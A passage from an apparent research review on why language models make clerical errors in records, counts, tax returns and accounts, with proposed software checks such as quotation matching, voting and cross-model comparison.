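The researchers also tried constrained decoding with three models on the meeting transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid records rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and its value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from records that had previously scored zero because they were invalid. Among valid records, its accuracy was about 28% with or without constrained decoding, and the other two models' accuracy also changed by less than a point.

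Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) found in *LLMStructBench* that enforcing a schema can even increase the number of wrong values. They had 22 open models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) turn 995 short emails, such as equipment requests and sick notes, into records. The table compares results with and without enforcing the schema. In both cases, the prompt included the schema and an example. The first two rows count records, and the last two count individual faults.

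| Outcome, all models together | Prompt only | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Unusable replies | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Some of the additional wrong values come from replies that were unusable without enforcement and so had no values to count. DeepSeek-R1 14B had only one such reply, but the number of records it got fully right fell from 433 without enforcement to 364 with it, so unusable replies can't explain its results. GPT-4o, included for comparison, had errors in 473 records without enforcement and 555 with it. Enforcement likely adds errors because a model that is uncertain about a field can no longer leave it out and has to write something.

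Tenckhoff and colleagues ranked the set-ups by deducting two points for a missing value and one for a wrong value. The opposite weighting would make more sense for a drug dose, since software can easily detect an empty field but not a plausible wrong number.

Size helped a lot at first and then very little. Without enforcement, Gemma 3 got about 10% of the records fully right with 1 billion parameters, 49% with 12 billion and 52% with 27 billion. In the DeepSeek-R1 series, missing fields had almost disappeared by 7 billion parameters, but even the 70-billion-parameter model got at least one value wrong in about half the emails. GPT-4o also got 52% of the records fully right. Strict scoring may explain some of this plateau, because GPT-4o and the largest Gemma both scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for nearly matching text.

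### Right answers in other words

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows how much strict matching can distort a result. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which services a doctor may bill together. Models answered each question twice, once from memory and once with the text of the rule in the prompt. If a model was wrong both times, Epstein classed the error as a reasoning failure.

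An early version with 25 models had 168 reasoning failures among 3,042 pairs of answers. Epstein read them and found that many were correct answers written differently from the answer key. One model had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another had typed a range with a longer dash. Epstein gave nine of the questions a fixed list of answer options and ran the models on them again. Reasoning failures on those nine fell from 107 to 16, which brought the total down to 77.

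Some of that fall may have occurred because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it. Ignoring capitals, dashes, underscores and opening words such as "the" would have fixed only 25 of the 107. Most of the others were paraphrases that a person would have to judge. So the wording penalty was substantial, but its exact size is unknown.

Many models still got one of the revised questions wrong even when they were given the rule. The rule applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of 28 models answered that no exception applies. This error resembles the negation slips in an earlier section.

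Answer keys can be wrong as well. For a question about preventing rheumatic fever from returning, Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, although the national guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong.

### Faults of form that hide other faults

A model's record can also fail the format check, and the error message doesn't always name every error. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to produce records from a schema in the prompt. When an attempt failed, the software sent the error message back to the model, which could retry up to three times.

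The check rejected 1,126 attempts (28%), 878 of them from Claude Haiku 4.5. The other models' failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. The most common fault, in 681 of the failures, was putting the record inside a code fence, a pair of markers that make a chat window display text as code. A strict program can't read a record with these markers around it.

Only 48% of the fenced records were valid once the fence was removed. The other 354 had another fault, usually a piece of text longer than the schema allowed. The error message showed only that the software couldn't read the record, so the model fixed the fence, and the length error appeared only on the next try, if there was one. Haiku used up all its tries in 24 cases, and every one ended with text that was too long in a field that had been too long from the start.

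A newer model can bring back an old fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced a fence in 502 attempts, but fences caused 41 of Sonnet 5's 67 failures.

Verma didn't check whether the values were right, but one case shows that a format check can reject a faithful value. When an item's name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model gave it the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which failed because identifiers had to begin with a letter.

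### Clinical records

Evidence from real medical documents suggests that models omit or misplace information more often than they invent it. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), an open-weight model sorted the contents of radiology reports into templates. Hospital residents found content that the original report didn't support in 1.0% of 513 X-ray reports and 1.5% of 407 CT reports.

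The study also classified the main error in the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each kind. Of these 100 reports, 63 were incomplete, 29 had wrong or misplaced content, four had invented content, and four had no classification. A model shouldn't need medical judgment to copy a finding into the right field, so most of these look like bookkeeping errors. But the sample contains only the worst reports, so it doesn't show how common such errors are across all reports.

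Swapping left and right is among the most dangerous value errors because either side is a valid entry. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tests whether models can find five types of error by comparing a report's findings with its conclusion. These include swapping left and right, naming the wrong organ, and reversing whether disease is present. The task measures how well models detect swaps, not how often they make them.

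Choosing a billing code is harder, mainly because a model has to know the rules. The 28 models in Epstein's study answered 64.8% of the billing questions correctly from memory. Across all subjects, 684 of 791 failures (86%) disappeared once the model had the text of the rule. Bookkeeping can therefore explain only a small part of those errors. Some of the rest may be chance, since two identical runs of one model disagreed on 2.8% of answers.

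### Tax returns

A tax return is a hard test because an error on one line can carry into the lines that depend on it. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple US returns, giving them all the information they needed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns. With each line allowed to be up to $5 off, it got 52% of the returns right.

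Many of those small differences arose because the models calculated the tax from the percentage rates, while the official instructions require people with incomes under $100,000 to look it up in a printed table. Claude Opus 4, for example, correctly calculated $2,789 from the rates, but the table gives $2,792. Other errors were simple bookkeeping mistakes, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped the first two lines of a form, entering the household's income where the number of people in it belonged.

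Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, gave newer models returns for the 2025 tax year.

| Model | Web search | Returns right | Right within $5 | Cells right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | No | 38% | 54% | 83.2% |
| GPT-6 | Yes | 66% | 78% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 40% | 50% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 64% | 76% | 89.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 40% | 50% | 83.5% |
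| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 48% | 64% | 84.4% |
| Kimi K3 | No | 6% | 12% | 64.5% |

Without search, the best models did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier, though the returns were for a different year.

Han and colleagues don't separate slips from misunderstandings, but the table allows a rough estimate for GPT-6. Without search, it got 62% of the returns wrong. Search reduced that to 34%, so missing information probably accounts for nearly half of the failures. In another 12% of returns, no line was off by more than $5, which may again be due to method. The remaining 22% of returns had larger errors, and bookkeeping errors could account for any part of these.

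Vals AI's *tax agent bench*, another test of tax work, also suggests that calculation is not the main difficulty. The top five models all scored above 83% on calculations, the easiest category, while the best score on forms and filings was 73%.

Models did much better when they translated the tax forms into a program that calculated the returns. GPT-6's program got 95% of the returns right on the first try and 100% after GPT-6 corrected it using sample returns. The percentages suggest that the programs were tested on 40 returns and the direct answers on 50, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference.

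A program can still contain a bookkeeping error. The researchers examined 50 of the formulas Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and found errors in six. One, for a Virginia form, looked up a spouse's date of birth under "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon. It therefore never found the date, and a spouse born in 1956 didn't get the exemption for people aged 65 or over.

An error in a formula affects every return that uses it. In a test on 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 wrote a wrong formula for the refund. Its program got 91% of the cells right but only 35% of the returns, because every return with a refund was wrong.

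### Accounts kept over many months

In financial bookkeeping, one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an error can carry forward. A 2025 test called AccountingBench had models keep a real software company's books for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

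Part of the problem may be the notes a model keeps for itself. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), models had to record who had paid for what in a long conversation. Most often they left transactions out, but they also entered some twice and made others up. Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes included a payment for a sandwich that nobody in the conversation had mentioned.

More recent work shows a different balance between slips and errors of judgment. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the monthly closing of a company's books, such as reconciling two sets of records. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks for invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average and completed a task without any fault in 9.5% of attempts. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in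 all eight attempts. The researchers chose tasks that three earlier models did badly on, so these success rates are probably lower than a company would see in its everyday work.

They also had a language model classify 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. In the largest group, 22 attempts, the model reasoned incorrectly about something other than numbers. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In another 16 attempts, the model filtered, matched or combined data incorrectly. In seven, the model found a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it.

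Those seven attempts, 9% of the total, are the clearest bookkeeping errors. Adding all the data-handling errors would raise the share to 31%, but Benchek and colleagues define these as choosing the wrong method, which is closer to an error of judgment. None of the 74 attempts fell into the categories for ignoring a "not", calculating wrongly or misstating a correct result in the final answer. But each attempt got only one label, so a slip that accompanied a bigger mistake wouldn't show up.

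*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, found a similar pattern. Among the 12 stronger agents, based on Claude and GPT models, errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13% of the faulty attempts, while misread instructions and poor professional judgment caused 85%. Among the eight weaker agents, based on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 47% and 52%. The stronger agents also failed on fewer tasks, so they made far fewer building errors. Still, the 85% may include some bookkeeping errors. In one type of error counted as a misreading, agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. They may have misunderstood the pay schedule or forgotten to halve the amount.

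## Why some of these errors outlast scaling

There are five main explanations for why bookkeeping errors persist in larger models. A model may work out the right result but fail to output it, its architecture may make exact tracking hard, its training may reward guessing, it may have had too little practice, or the tests may exaggerate the problem. Several can be true at once, and each fits some errors much better than others.

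### Right inside, wrong in the answer

Most of the evidence that models lose results before the output comes from probes. When a model miscounted a short list, a probe could usually still find the true count. Zhou and colleagues found that "not" shifted the scores toward the right answer even in models that then got the question wrong. Wong and colleagues could read the position of the winning option before they could read its letter. They didn't study cases where the model gave the wrong letter, so the evidence is weakest for that error.

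A probe that is right more often than the model will sometimes be right by chance when the model is wrong, so *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* examines the wrong answers separately. On these, the probe for the true count was right 85% to 96% of the time, while a second probe, trained to predict the number the model wrote, was right only 40% to 76% of the time. The models' internal states thus reflected the right count better than the wrong one they gave.

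But a readable signal can be too rough to give an exact answer. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, a formula fitted to Qwen3-8B's internal states explained 91% of the variation in a running count of up to 10. Its estimates were still typically off by more than half an item, and an attempt to identify the exact count from the same states succeeded only 46% of the time.

A readable signal also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Pushing the model's states along the direction found with the formula didn't reliably raise or lower its answer. Dai and Fan found something similar in six other models. Copying the whole final state from one prompt into another carried over the first digits of the answer, but copying only the readable count never did.

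If the fault lies between the result and the output, larger models might simply get better at that step. The Qwen 2.5 family suggests that they do:

| Model | Model's answer right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 57.5% | 92.7% |
| 32 billion | 70.4% | 92.3% |
| 72 billion | 88.7% | 95.8% |

The count was almost as easy to read from the smallest model's internal activity as from the largest's, so most of the improvement seems to have come from larger models being better at producing the count in their output. This kind of error therefore doesn't necessarily persist as models get larger.

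This explanation works least well for long rows of identical items. Once a row exceeded a model's capacity, Dai and Fan could not find the exact count anywhere they looked. A more complicated probe might find it, but so far there is no evidence that these models have an exact count to output.

### What attention can count in one pass

Attention gives each earlier token a weight and returns a weighted average of the information from all of them. Because the weights always add up to 1, the average preserves proportions but not totals. Three a's among six letters and 30 a's among 60 both come out as one half, so the model needs another way to get the count.

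*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways a model can count how often a token appears in a text. One is to give each token in the vocabulary its own dimension in the token vectors. The average of the vectors across the text then contains each token's share of the text in a separate dimension, and the count is that share times the text's length. This works perfectly only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary. Real models have thousands of dimensions and often more than 100,000 tokens, so the tokens' vectors overlap and their counts interfere with each other.

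The other way to count is to attend only to copies of the token being counted. If there are k copies, each gets 1/k of the attention, and the network has to turn that fraction back into k. This gets harder as the count rises, since 1/10 and 1/11 differ by about 0.009 but 1/100 and 1/101 by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that does this conversion must grow in proportion to the length of the longest text it has to handle.

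Limited numerical precision makes this worse. In bf16, a compact number format that many models use, 1/100 and 1/101 are different numbers, but 1/300 and 1/301 round to the same one. 300 isn't a hard limit, because a model can combine many attention heads and do some calculations at higher precision.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compare a text with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. They prove that if the effect of position fades with distance, the model's final internal states for the two texts get closer as the texts get longer. Eventually the number format can't represent the difference, and the model has to respond to both in the same way.

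They also gave Gemini 1.5 a row of 1s ending in a single 0 and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, the model started to answer 1. It did better when the row alternated between 0s and 1s, or when the prompt included a hint to check carefully. The hint's success suggests that the model could still detect the 0 at that length.

If such limits cause the errors, larger models should count further but still fail at some point. That fits the Qwen3.5 models, where a more than fortyfold increase in size only doubled the capacity. But the theory doesn't predict where a real model will fail. For networks of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues prove that counting the most frequent token requires a sensitivity to small changes in the input that grows at least in proportion to

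√n × m^(1/d),

where n is the length of the text, m the size of the vocabulary and d the number of dimensions. With realistic values of m = 128,000 and d = 4,096, the second factor is only 1.003, so this bound says very little about the effect of a large vocabulary on a real model. Dai and Fan note that no theoretical result predicts or rules out counting at any particular length.

Another result from Dai and Fan is a more serious problem for the explanation that models blur identical tokens together. When their six open models counted one kind of item scattered among others, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts the same models handled easily in rows of identical items. If blurring were the main cause, the rows of identical items should have been harder.

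Overlapping columns explain that result better. Yehudai and colleagues also found that Gemini and Gemma models counted well when a text contained two kinds of token but got worse as the number of kinds grew, regardless of the text's length. However, all seven models tested in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is hard to explain if more tokens make counting harder, though random strings may also be easier to tell apart.

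### What written steps add

Writing out steps lets a model replace one large calculation with many small ones. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, models counted records scattered through a long text. When they answered without reasoning, median accuracy on 1,000-token texts fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with 20. The researchers looked closely at two models, and both spread their attention over all the records at once when they answered.

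With reasoning, the models looked up one record at a time, and average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points. On texts with ten records, the researchers could identify the running count from Qwen3-8B's internal state 98% of the time, compared with 46% without reasoning.

Each lookup can still fail, and small failure rates compound across many records. A model also has to tell which record comes next, which it can't do in a row of identical marks.

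### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models make up facts because of how developers train and test them.

The first reason concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Suppose we test whether answers are valid by accepting those to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating answers will be at least roughly twice the rate at which this test misclassifies them. The test can't distinguish a stranger's real birthday from a false one, so the model will generate false birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

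The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and deducting

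t / (1 − t)

points for each wrong answer, where t is the required confidence. If t is 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it does better to abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so an ordinary accuracy ranking would have favoured the less cautious version. Under scoring that deducted a point for each error, abstaining when its answers disagreed raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

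OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* applies only partly to bookkeeping. One reason it gives that accuracy will never reach 100% at any model size is that some questions have no available answer. That reason doesn't apply when the answer is in the prompt.

Kalai and colleagues discuss one bookkeeping error. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. They attribute this to the model being poor at the task, not to a missing fact, and point out that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and counts correctly. Their proof shows that a model poor at counting will make counting errors, but it doesn't explain why the model is poor at counting.

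The argument about scoring is more useful here because it could explain why a model that has lost count gives a round number instead of reporting that it lost count. It may also help explain why developers put little effort into consistency, although Kalai and colleagues don't make this point. Raising accuracy on easy questions from 98% to 99.9% removes 95% of the errors but adds less than two points to the average score. Developers can often raise the average more by improving accuracy on hard questions. If this is right, larger models will keep making occasional slips until developers start to reward repeated success.

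Answer mismatches are the hardest errors to explain this way. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote "True" in its working but answered "False", it did not need to guess, and ordinary scoring would have rewarded it for giving the answer it had already worked out.

### Too little practice

People rarely write questions such as "Which item is third from the end?", so a model may see few examples in training. If so, training a larger model on the same data should help only a little, while a modest amount of targeted training should help a lot.

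Zhang and colleagues found the clearest support for this. Training Qwen3.5-4B on list positions more than doubled its score on Python expressions, which it had not been trained on. The 2-billion-parameter version also improved from 19.2% to 31.4%. But the test had only 100 questions, so the nine-point gain of the much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be partly due to chance.

Training can also carry over from synthetic images to real ones. In *Getting to the Point* (2026), researchers trained models to count objects in synthetic images, in some cases having them list each object's coordinates first. All but one of the models then did better on real images than they had without training. However, a model's final number often differed from the number of objects it had pointed to, so counting the coordinates could give a better result.

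*MatheMagic* (2025) reports much worse results from training a model on arithmetic with altered rules. Accuracy rose by as much as 60.6 percentage points on the training questions, but the model mostly failed on new questions of the same kinds. Training on a single rule made it worse at all the others. This is weak evidence about bookkeeping, because the model had to work out each rule from examples, which is harder than following a known procedure.

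Length is a more relevant obstacle. Yehudai and colleagues trained small models from scratch to count, and the models failed on texts that were longer than their training texts or had more kinds of token. The negation training called ALiT worked on five question sets that the model hadn't trained on. Training seems to transfer better to new wording and formats than to longer inputs. This suggests that lack of practice isn't the whole problem, because if it were, a model that had learned to count 50 items should have little trouble with 100.

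### Unnatural tests

Some of the measured errors would disappear under fairer conditions. Researchers often forbid reasoning and tools, ask questions nobody would ask in practice, or mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, as happened in Epstein's medical test. If test conditions were the main cause, strong models would make very few of these errors in ordinary use, whatever their size.

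Dai and Fan's counting test is artificial, and how far a model can count depends heavily on the symbols and separators in the row. But asking for the number in words instead of digits did not change the median capacity, and they found no prompt that worked better than the original.

Dai and Fan also found a link between counting and practical work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete. Across 24 models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with counting capacity after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability. The result held after they corrected for having compared counting capacity with 66 benchmarks, which made a chance match more likely. It is less clear whether counting capacity helps predict METR's estimate for a new model, because adding it to a general ability score improved predictions only slightly, and the gain could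 have been zero. Counting may reflect something that matters in long tasks, but the evidence is limited.

The tax programs are better evidence against blaming the tests for these errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was doing a realistic task and could write code, yet it left a colon out of a label, and an older spouse lost a tax exemption as a result. Neither an odd question nor strict grading explains that error.

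### Which explanation fits which error

| Error | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong option letter | The model picks an option but fails to find its letter | Nobody has traced real errors to this step |
| Ignored "not" | The "not" has too little effect on the answer, and training can strengthen it | Most of the test questions are unnatural |
| Wrong count of a short list | The count doesn't reach the output | The evidence comes from older models |
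| Lost count in a long row | Architecture | More practice might extend the range |
| Neighbouring item | Too little practice | Training leaves many errors |
| Answer that contradicts the working | The result doesn't reach the final answer | The model may have answered before it worked |
| Wrong value in a record | No single cause, and strict grading inflates the rate | Few studies separate slips from misunderstandings |

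Causal masking may also contribute to position preferences in multiple-choice questions, according to a survey by Song and colleagues. Under causal masking, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, which can favour some positions whatever the training data.

Architecture and lack of practice are the two most evenly matched explanations for why models lose count in long rows. To separate them, researchers could train several sizes of one model family on the same rows of up to 500 items, then test them on rows of up to 1,000 with new symbols. If lack of practice is the cause, even the smallest model should learn to count to about 500. If architecture is the cause, the smaller models should stop well short of that, however long they train, and the larger ones should get further. A model that counts perfectly to 500 but fails soon afterwards would have learned to count within the training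 range without learning a general method.

For errors with short lists and negation, the two closest competing explanations are that the model computes the right result but doesn't use it in its output, and that it hasn't had enough practice computing the result. Researchers could test these by training only the model's last few layers. If the earlier layers already compute the right result, this should remove most of the errors. If it removes few of them but training the whole model fixes them, the earlier layers probably weren't producing a good enough result.

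## Checks for records where a wrong value does harm

A model that fills 99.5% of fields correctly still spoils many records, because each record has many fields. If a record has 40 fields and errors are independent, the chance that every field is right is

0.995^40 ≈ 0.82,

so nearly one record in five contains a wrong value. To get 99% of records fully right, the model could make only about one error in 4,000 fields.

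Errors often cluster, so more records are error-free than this calculation suggests. At one site in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, staff entered about 690 values per person and got 2.12% of them wrong. If the errors had been independent, almost every person's record would have contained at least one. Only 44% did, and those records averaged 33 errors each.

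How much harm the errors do depends on more than their number:

expected harm = values entered × error rate × chance that no later check catches an error × cost of an uncaught error.

With 10,000 records of 40 fields each, a 0.5% error rate produces 2,000 wrong values. If a later check catches 90% of them and each of the remaining 200 costs £50, the total cost is £10,000, compared with £100,000 without the check. It makes sense to do this calculation separately for each field, because a wrong postcode delays a letter but a wrong dose can kill. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) takes a similar approach to extracting data from medical studies, with three levels of automation that depend on how complex and risky each type of data is.

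A check may catch fewer errors than expected, especially if it consists of a person reading through finished records. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields. If most of those inspection errors are misses, a reader would leave roughly 330 to 600 of the 2,000 wrong values in place.

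### Matching the check to the error

Telling a model to check its work does little. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, asking three older models to reflect on their answers raised the share of background details without errors by only 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points. A check designed for a particular error can do better if it lets ordinary software detect that error. The checks below are based mainly on how the errors arise, so anyone who adopts them should measure what they catch on real records.

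**Option letters.** The model should write the option's text next to its letter, so that software can reject "B, Canberra" when B is Sydney. A model that has chosen an option can usually write its text correctly even if it gets the letter wrong. It is better still for the model to write only the text and for software to look up the letter. Neither method catches the error when the model chose the wrong option to begin with.

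**Neighbouring items.** A wrong row number usually points to a row that exists, so software accepts it. If the model writes "Dunn, born 4 May 1961: 6 mg" instead of "row 4: 6 mg", software can check the name and birth date against the patient list, and a garbled name will usually match nobody. For passages in long documents, search software can first narrow down where the model looks. In McCammon's transcript tests, this raised accuracy and cut the average cost of a correct answer from 5.5 to 0.45 cents.

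Questions to the model are safer without negation, so "Which patients must pay?" is better than "Which patients are not exempt from the charge?" For medical findings, a field can offer "present", "ruled out" and "not mentioned", so that the model has to record a negative finding as a value.

Another option is to ask in separate requests whether a report confirms a fracture and whether it rules one out. If the model says yes to both, software can detect the error without knowing the correct answer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied such pairs, including the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is consistently wrong, so the check misses it. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that when two models accepted the same false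 claim, both also accepted its opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, and the check would have missed the rest.

**Counts and sums.** The model can identify the items, but software should count and add them, preferably from the stored file and not from the model's copy. If a model has to do the arithmetic, Sato recommends measuring its zero-error horizon with several prompts and using the lowest result as the limit for safety-critical work. Even within that limit, correct answers aren't guaranteed.

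**Answers that contradict the working.** The model should write its working first and label the result, so that software can compare it with the final field. The software would then flag a record that gives a total of £125 when the working gives £135. It should send that record to a person rather than copy the result across, because the final field is sometimes the correct one. This check can't detect a mistake in the working that carries through to the final field.

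**Wrong values from the source.** The model can quote the passage that supports each value, and software can check that the quotation appears in the doctor's note and contains the value. If the model recorded "right" for Ms Reyes and quoted "Fracture of the left wrist", the software would find "left" instead of "right". The quotation should cover a whole sentence or table row. Otherwise the model could accurately quote "acute fracture" from "no acute fracture", or a dose from another patient's row, and the wrong value would pass the check.

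Models often omit information, and their quotations don't reveal what is missing. Software can help a reviewer find omissions by highlighting the source sentences that the model didn't quote for any field.

Schema validation and rules that connect several fields cannot replace these checks, because neither compares the record with the source. Verma's schema included four such rules, one of which required the stated number of facts to match the number listed. Breaking one of these rules was not the main fault in any of the 1,126 rejected attempts, so the records were usually internally consistent, but they could still have been wrong. A limit on doses will reject 40,000 mg but accept 600 mg in place of 400 mg. A check digit in a patient number will catch most typing errors, but not a valid number that belongs to someone else.

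### Asking again and asking another model

Running a request three times and taking the most common answer works well against occasional errors. If each run has an independent 2% chance of getting a field wrong, at least two of the three will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the model gets the same 2% of fields wrong on every run. In Humanity's First Exam, nearly all of the best model's remaining errors were of this kind.

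Consistent answers can therefore give false confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed data from a graduate computing course in which 53 participants drew 50 answers to each question they were assigned. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The questions needed expert knowledge, so the error rate for bookkeeping should be much lower. Shuffling the options showed that part of the consistency came from a bias towards certain positions, which is another reason to vary the order of the options between runs.

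A second model helps to the extent that its errors fall on different fields. Gorbett and colleagues use this formula:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent). Suppose two models each get 0.5% of the 400,000 values wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 values. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between open models' written answers, both will be wrong on about 507. Comparing their answers would then reveal only about three-quarters of the first model's 2,000 errors, assuming that both models give the same wrong value whenever both are wrong. The 0.25 correlation is only a rough guide because it comes from true-or-false claims on which the models made many more errors.

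Errors overlapped more in a test with real documents. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models fill 48 fields for each of eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 got 25 of the 384 fields wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 21 wrong. Independent errors would have coincided in one or two fields, but both models were wrong in 15, a correlation of about 0.63. Comparing the models' answers might have exposed only 10 of GPT-5.2's 25 errors, or more if the models gave different wrong values in the fields they both got wrong. Some of the overlap could come from mistakes in the reference answers, which two medical students and a surgical resident prepared.

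Vivekanantha and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but their counts add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. Someone also has to work out which model is right for each of those fields.

Many other studies have found shared errors:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.
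- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. No vote among them could have got those right. Correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many joint failures.

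Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates what a panel of models is worth:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. With an average correlation of 0.39, their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more such models could never raise that above about 2.6.

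Choosing models from different families helps a little at most. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that they correlated at 0.26 between families and 0.36 within them. Yet pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the judgments, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

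Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites a study in which single models extracted about 80% of data correctly, while answers on which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed were 94% correct. A second model is best used to find disagreements for a person to resolve. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a majority vote discarded many correct answers that a reviewer might have recognised.

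### Giving the model less to do

Another approach is to give the model fewer opportunities for error. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested this on questions about computer programs, such as how a user's input reaches a database. The analysis tool Joern can answer these questions, but only if they are written in its own query language. Narasimhan compared three designs. In the first, the model wrote the query. In the second, it filled in a form with fixed fields, such as the type of query and its start and end points, and ordinary code built the query. In the third, the model worked as an agent, calling analysis tools in several steps before writing the answer.

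Four open models attempted 20 tasks three times with each design. The table shows how often the result was right.

| Model | Writes the query | Fills in the form | Works as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

Technical failures ruined most of the larger Llama model's runs as an agent. As agents, the other three models solved no task that they hadn't also solved with the form, although the largest of them used about eight times as many tokens as it did with the form.

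The form helped the small models less because they often filled it in incorrectly. Only 65% of attempts by the smaller Qwen model and 53% by the smaller Llama model produced a usable query. Constrained decoding might prevent many of these failures. But the two large models produced a usable query every time, and more than 40% of their results were still wrong. The form prevented errors in the query language but didn't ensure that the model chose the right values.

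The test probably favours the form, since Narasimhan wrote both the 20 tasks and the code that turns forms into queries, and that code covers every task. A real user will sometimes ask for something that the form can't express. The models are also old, and newer ones may write better queries. Still, the result fits the tax tests, where models did much better when a program calculated the returns.

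### Comparing models with people

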